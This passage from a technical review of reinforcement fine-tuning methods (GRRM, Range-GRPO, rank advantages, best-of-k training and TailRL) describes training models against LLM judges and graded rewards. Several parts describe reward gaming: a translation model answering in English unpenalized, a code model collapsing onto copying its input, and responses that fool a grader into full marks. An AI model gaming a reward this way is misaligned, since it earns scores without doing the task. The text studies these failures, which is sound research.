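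In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have the judge read all the candidate translations at once, write a comparison and then give scores that match its ranking. A judge that scores one translation at a time often gives several the top score. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56% of pairs correctly when it scored translations separately and 70% when it saw them together. On a set of idioms and slang, accuracy rose from 51% to 89%.

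They then trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model with different rewards. A separate language model graded the translations out of 100:

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement fine-tuning | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Judge scoring one at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
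| Judge comparing the group | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The scores in the third row collapsed because the model often answered in English whatever the target language, and the judge failed to penalize it. Scoring translations separately doesn't always cause this collapse. Training with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference, as the reward reached 82.0 in the last column. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that group-wise judging may still give a high score to the best translation in a uniformly poor group.

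### Intervals for uncertain scores

Ranking treats every gap as equally trustworthy. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, keep the size of the gaps but give less weight to uncertain ones. They use a small set of labelled examples to turn each judge-based score into an interval with midpoint $c_i$ and half-width $h_i$. The advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}\,(c_i - c_j)$$

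The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the intervals widen. If all the intervals have zero width, the formula gives the reward minus the group mean.

One group of eight answers from Lee and colleagues' training logs shows how ranking can penalize a correct answer. Six correct answers had the interval 0.71 to 1.00, a seventh correct answer had 0.48 to 1.00, and a wrong answer had 0.00 to 0.12. Subtracting the mean midpoint gives the seventh answer an advantage of −0.002, while Range-GRPO gives it +0.003. Lee and colleagues present this as a corrected sign, but both values are close to zero. Evenly spaced ranks would give the seventh answer −1.43, nearly as bad as the wrong answer's −2, because seventh place out of eight is low however good the answer is.

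Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 labelled math problems and 1,024 unlabelled general questions. Range-GRPO averaged 42.7% on math and 56.6% on other subjects, compared with 40.6% and 52.9% for the best alternative. No run used only the midpoints, so these results don't isolate the effect of the intervals. A smaller synthetic test included such runs. Range-GRPO's accuracy was 39.4%, compared with 31.8% for the best midpoint version, but the results varied too much across the three runs to show whether the intervals helped.

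### Effects on exploration

These papers mostly compare average accuracy or win rates, so the effects of ranking on exploration have to be inferred largely from how ranking works. Ranks provide a signal whenever scores differ, even if every response fails. This can help at the start, when a binary reward would give nothing to learn from. Any graded reward does the same under GRPO, which also magnifies tiny differences, whereas RLOO's updates shrink as the responses become more alike.

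The same property amplifies noise later in training. Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both follow a normal distribution, the reward model misorders about 6% of pairs. Once training has reduced the standard deviation in quality to 0.1, the reward model misorders 35%. The rank advantages still run from +2 to −2, while RLOO's would shrink to about a fifth of their earlier size. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) shows for a simplified policy that such ranking errors can move the model in the wrong direction.

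Noise can also reduce variety. If a policy has two equally good responses and random errors decide which one ranks higher, the gap between the policy's underlying scores for them follows a random walk. As the gap grows in either direction, the policy increasingly repeats one of the responses. A slight bias toward long answers in the reward model would be worse, because it decides the whole ranking once the answers are otherwise equal. GOPO's results show no clear sign of damage late in training. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its win rate on summaries fell from 57% over the first three checkpoints to 50% over the last three, but the other two models showed no such decline.

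Ranks also don't show whether the best response is good. A program that passes 10% of its tests gets +2 if the others pass fewer, the same as a perfect program would. The group's average rank never changes, so the trainer needs a separate measure of the model's improvement. Fixed anchors avoid both problems, because a group of equally bad responses would lose to every anchor and produce no update.

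Finally, the cap at +2 gives rare successes less weight in large groups. If one rollout in 64 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 7.9, while ranking gives it +2. That protects training from a lucky guess or a grading error, but a real discovery also gets only about a quarter of the reinforcement it would get under GRPO.

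## Can graded rewards favour the best responses over the average?

Evenly spaced ranks limit how much credit an outstanding response can earn. Other methods give such responses extra weight, because a user who can sample many responses and keep the best one cares little about the average. Suppose one policy always earns 0.5, while another earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.5, so training on average reward favours neither, but the best of four responses earns 0.5 under the first policy and 0.94 on average under the second.

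### Training for the best of several samples

An early method of this kind searched for mathematical formulas. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, had a small neural network write formulas and rewarded each one for how closely it fitted a dataset. Only the best formula found in the whole search mattered, so they maximized the average reward of the top share $\varepsilon$ of samples and ignored the rest:

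$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r \mid r \ge r_\varepsilon\right], \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(r - r_\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid r \ge r_\varepsilon\right]$$

Here $r_\varepsilon$ is the lowest reward within that top share and is also the baseline. Petersen and colleagues call this method a risk-seeking policy gradient. On 12 test formulas with 100 runs each, it recovered the exact formula 83.6% of the time, against 46.7% for the ordinary policy gradient. For $\sqrt{x}$ the rates were 96% and 5%, even though the ordinary gradient ended with the higher average reward.

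Walder and Karkhanis extended their pass@k method to graded rewards by training for best-of-k. In a group of $n$ rollouts, each rollout earns what it adds to the best reward in a set of $k$, averaged over all possible sets:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| = k} \left(\max_{j \in S} r_j - \max_{j \in S,\ j \neq i} r_j\right)$$

For the eight programs described at the start, with $k = 4$, the perfect program gets 0.111, each program at 0.9 gets 0.061, each at 0.5 gets 0.004, and the rest get 0. With $k = 8$, only the perfect program gets more than 0. It gets 0.1, which is its lead over the programs at 0.9.

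They tested this on short Python problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. Compared with ordinary training, training for $k = 8$ raised Gemma 2 9B's score with 16 samples from 61.0% to 71.9%, but lowered its score with one sample from 37.7% to 35.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score with 16 samples rose from 72.8% to 79.3% and the score with one fell from 67.4% to 63.6%.

Both methods require the trainer to decide in advance how far to favour the top, by setting $\varepsilon$ or $k$.

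### A pass mark at every reward level

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that choice by treating every reward level as a separate pass mark. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that a response to a given prompt scores above $\tau$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward is the area under this curve. Their method, TailRL, maximizes the average of its logarithm instead:

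$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The policy that always earns 0.5 never scores higher, so its TailRL objective is minus infinity. The policy that earns 1 half the time has $p(\tau) = 0.5$ at every level, so its objective is $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69.

This is MaxRL applied at every reward level, so the levels the model rarely reaches get the most weight. With a binary reward, the two methods are identical. Patel and colleagues also split scores into pass/fail events, but used ten fixed thresholds.

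TailRL doesn't need a chosen $k$ because it includes every $k$. The best of $k$ samples misses level $\tau$ only if all $k$ samples miss it, so best-of-k equals $\int_0^1 [1-(1-p(\tau))^k]\,d\tau$. Combining this with the expansion of the logarithm used for MaxRL gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{TailRL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{best-of-}k$$

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same update as a form of supervised learning. The trainer draws a reward threshold at random, samples a response that clears it, and trains the model to imitate that response. The paper's main experiments use MaxRL, so they don't test TailRL further.

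### Sharing out each slice of reward

A trainer can't observe $p(\tau)$ directly and has to estimate the gradient from a group of $N$ rollouts. Suppose $m(\tau)$ of them score above $\tau$. At that one level, MaxRL averages $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the rollouts that pass, so each gets a weight of $1/m(\tau)$. Adding up these weights over all the levels that rollout $i$ clears gives its total:

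$$\omega_i = \int_0^{r_i} \frac{d\tau}{m(\tau)}$$

The count $m(\tau)$ changes only at rewards that occur in the group, so the integral reduces to a short sum. With the rewards sorted from lowest to highest and $r_{(0)} = \omega_{(0)} = 0$,

$$\omega_{(i)} = \omega_{(i-1)} + \frac{r_{(i)} - r_{(i-1)}}{N - i + 1}$$

In other words, the rollouts that reach a slice of reward share it equally. For the eight programs, there are four slices:

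| Slice of reward | Programs that reach it | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 6 | 0.033 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 3 | 0.133 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1 | 0.100 |

Each program collects the credit for every slice up to its own pass rate. The weights in a group always add up to its highest reward, which is 1 here, so their mean is 0.125. Subtracting the mean gives the advantages:

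| Share of tests passed | Weight | TailRL advantage | Pass-rate reward, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.327 | +0.202 | +1.31 |
| 0.9 (two programs) | 0.227 | +0.102 | +1.05 |
| 0.5 (two programs) | 0.093 | −0.032 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.033 | −0.092 | −0.79 |
| 0 (two programs) | 0 | −0.125 | −1.31 |

Under TailRL, the perfect program's advantage is about twice that of a near-miss, compared with 1.25 times under GRPO. The two near-misses together still receive half of the positive weight, down from 62%, so TailRL weakens the pull towards them without removing it. If a dead end has a higher pass rate than a fixable program, TailRL also favours the dead end.

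TailRL changes the relative sizes of the advantages within a group only if the group contains at least three different rewards. With two, its advantages differ from GRPO's only in overall scale.

TailRL has no setting for weighting different reward thresholds, but Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that stretching the reward scale around some thresholds is equivalent to giving them more weight. Squaring the pass rate, as Fu and colleagues did, would therefore make TailRL put more weight on the higher thresholds.

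### Boxes, mazes and clicks

The first experiment trained an image model to draw a box around an object, with the overlap between its box and the correct one as the reward. The model chooses among 6.25 million possible boxes, few enough to calculate the TailRL objective exactly. Training on that exact objective roughly matched or beat standard supervised losses, which use the correct coordinates directly. TailRL with 16 sampled boxes per image outperformed GRPO and RLOO with 1,024.

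The same task shows what a pass mark discards. The team trained MaxRL on binary rewards with a pass mark at 50% or 75% overlap, and compared the share of test images on which each model's box exceeded a given overlap:

| Training reward | Above 50% overlap | Above 75% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, pass mark at 50% | about 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Binary, pass mark at 75% | about 78% | about 63% | 24% |
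| Graded, TailRL | about 78% | about 63% | about 39% |

The model learned to meet each binary reward's pass mark but not to go much further. More rollouts didn't help, because passable and excellent boxes received the same reward.

The second experiment tested whether TailRL can learn from very rare successes. A model with 3 million parameters had to find the shortest path through a 17 × 17 maze written as text. Half of the reward was for ending near the goal and half for reaching it by a short route, so only a shortest path received the full reward of 1. The team saved seven checkpoints during supervised training, with success rates from 0.012% to 0.83%. They then ran 5,000 steps of reinforcement fine-tuning on each checkpoint, with 256 mazes per step and 16 rollouts per maze.

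At the lowest starting rate, that is about one shortest path every two steps. GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably from such poor starting points, although they received the same graded reward. TailRL did, and *The Tail and the Judge*, a master's thesis on the method (Ramasubramanian, 2026), reports that it went from a near-zero success rate to solving most mazes optimally. Walder and Karkhanis's method also improved from every starting point, but less than TailRL. When the model started with more successes, TailRL's lead with one attempt narrowed, but it still gained more from extra attempts.

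These mazes provided partial credit and an occasional success, unlike the path-finding task on which Prakash and Buvanesh's model never succeeded. The experiment had no run with MaxRL on shortest paths alone, so it doesn't show whether TailRL needed the partial credit.

In the third experiment, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to click the right place in a screenshot. The reward combined closeness to the target, a bonus for hitting it and a smaller bonus for a readable answer. TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with one attempt, but TailRL needed only 8 attempts with the smaller model and 4 with the larger one to match RLOO's pass@1024.

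Those ratios of 128 and 256 make the difference in accuracy sound larger than it is, because RLOO's curve flattens early and even a modest lead corresponds to a huge number of samples. At 128 attempts, TailRL led the better of GRPO and RLOO in nearly every category of software, by at most 12 points. Each method also had only one training run per model size.

### Collapse onto copying the input

In the fourth experiment, Qwen3-1.7B received a slow C++ program and had to write a faster one that produced the same output. A program that failed any test earned 0, and one that passed them all earned its speedup, so a program twice as fast earned 2. Copying the input always earned exactly 1, which gave the model an easy way to earn a moderate reward.

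Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The team then trained it for 300 steps with 64 programs per step and 16 rollouts each, three times per method:

| Method | Average reward late in training | Best-of-1024 speedup on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | just under 1 | 0.98 |
| RLOO | just under 1 | 0.96 |
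| TailRL | 2.92 | 7.7 |

With GRPO and RLOO, over 98% of programs passed every test because the model had learned to copy the input program. Its outputs became so uniform that even the fastest of 1,024 outputs was no faster than the input. TailRL produced more wrong programs but also many faster ones, and it was still improving when training ended.

Copying wasn't the best policy even for average reward, since TailRL's average was nearly three times as high. GRPO and RLOO therefore fell short on the average reward they were meant to maximize. The cause is probably the one Shang and colleagues studied, with copies as the near-misses.

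A typical early group shows how TailRL resists this. Suppose 12 of 16 programs fail, three are copies and one is three times as fast. The average reward is 0.375, so RLOO and GRPO give the fast program 4.2 times the advantage of a copy. TailRL splits the first unit of reward among the four correct programs and gives the other two units to the fast one alone, so its advantage after centring is 33 times a copy's.

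Later, when nine of the 16 rollouts are copies, six fail and one is a faster program, a copy still has a positive advantage under RLOO and GRPO. Under TailRL its advantage is now negative, so training makes copying less likely. This happens only if the group contains a faster program. If each rollout has a 2.1% chance of being faster, about 29% of groups of 16 contain at least one. In a group of only copies and failures, TailRL reinforces copying, as RLOO and GRPO do.

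Simple changes were sometimes enough to produce the best programs. On one test problem, computing the edit distance between two strings, TailRL's best of 64 attempts ran 27 times as fast as the original program. It kept the same algorithm but simplified the input and output functions and removed an unnecessary step that cleared a table of about a million entries. Such changes mostly save a fixed amount of time, so the speedup would probably be much smaller on long strings. The untrained model's best of 64 was about five times as fast as the original, while the models trained with GRPO and RLOO only returned the original program.

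### Group size and single-sample performance

As with MaxRL, TailRL's extra weight on rare outcomes depends on the group size. With $N$ rollouts, no level gets more than $N-1$ times its weight in ordinary training, so groups of two give no extra weight. In the maze task, where the starting success rate was 0.024%, TailRL learned almost nothing with 4 rollouts per maze but learned well with 16. The runs with 4 also used fewer total rollouts per step, so the lower weight may not be the only cause. GRPO and RLOO stayed at or near zero even with 256 rollouts per maze.

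Group size can also change which policy is best. Take the earlier choice between an approach that always earns 0.8 and one that earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. If the model uses the risky approach a share $q$ of the time, it scores above every level below 0.8 with probability $1-0.4q$, and above every higher level with probability $0.6q$. With unlimited rollouts, TailRL maximizes

$$0.8\log(1-0.4q) + 0.2\log(0.6q)$$

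which is highest at $q = 0.5$. The best share is 46% with groups of eight, 12% with groups of four and zero with groups of three. An even split earns 0.7 on average, compared with 0.8 for always playing safe, so TailRL can lower the average reward even when training works perfectly.

The experiments show little of this drawback. TailRL matched or beat GRPO and RLOO on average overlap, on clicks with one attempt and on average speedup. Its clearest loss was a lower share of correct programs. This matters a lot if nobody checks the output, though a user who can run the tests can keep the original program whenever a rewrite fails.

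### When the highest scores are wrong

Giving more weight to the highest scores also gives more weight to mistakes in those scores. Suppose 0.1% of responses are correct and another 0.9% fool the grader into awarding full marks. Any method that relies on this grader gives 90% of the credit for full marks to the responses that fooled it. In groups of 16, TailRL also weights full-mark responses about 14 times as heavily as average-reward training does, so the behaviour that fools the grader can spread faster.

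A single inflated score can also distort the updates for other responses in its group. In the earlier example of eight responses scored 1 through 8, raising the top score to 40 made GRPO push the second-best response down slightly. TailRL also pushes it down, about twice as hard relative to its push on the top response. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 limits this distortion, but the speedup reward had no upper limit.

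Random errors in the reward may be less of a problem than errors a model can exploit, because an exploit earns full reward every time the model uses it, while random noise raises the scores of different responses each time. Petersen and colleagues added random noise to every reward while searching for one of their formulas, and the risk-seeking method still recovered it reliably at high noise levels.

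Ramasubramanian and colleagues did not test TailRL with a flawed grader. For the speed task, they measured time on a simulated processor, which gives the same result on every run, so that timing noise couldn't be mistaken for a speedup. *The Tail and the Judge* warns that choosing the best of many samples fails if the judge is "wrong precisely where it matters". Its proposed remedy is for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, and doesn't apply to the graders used here.
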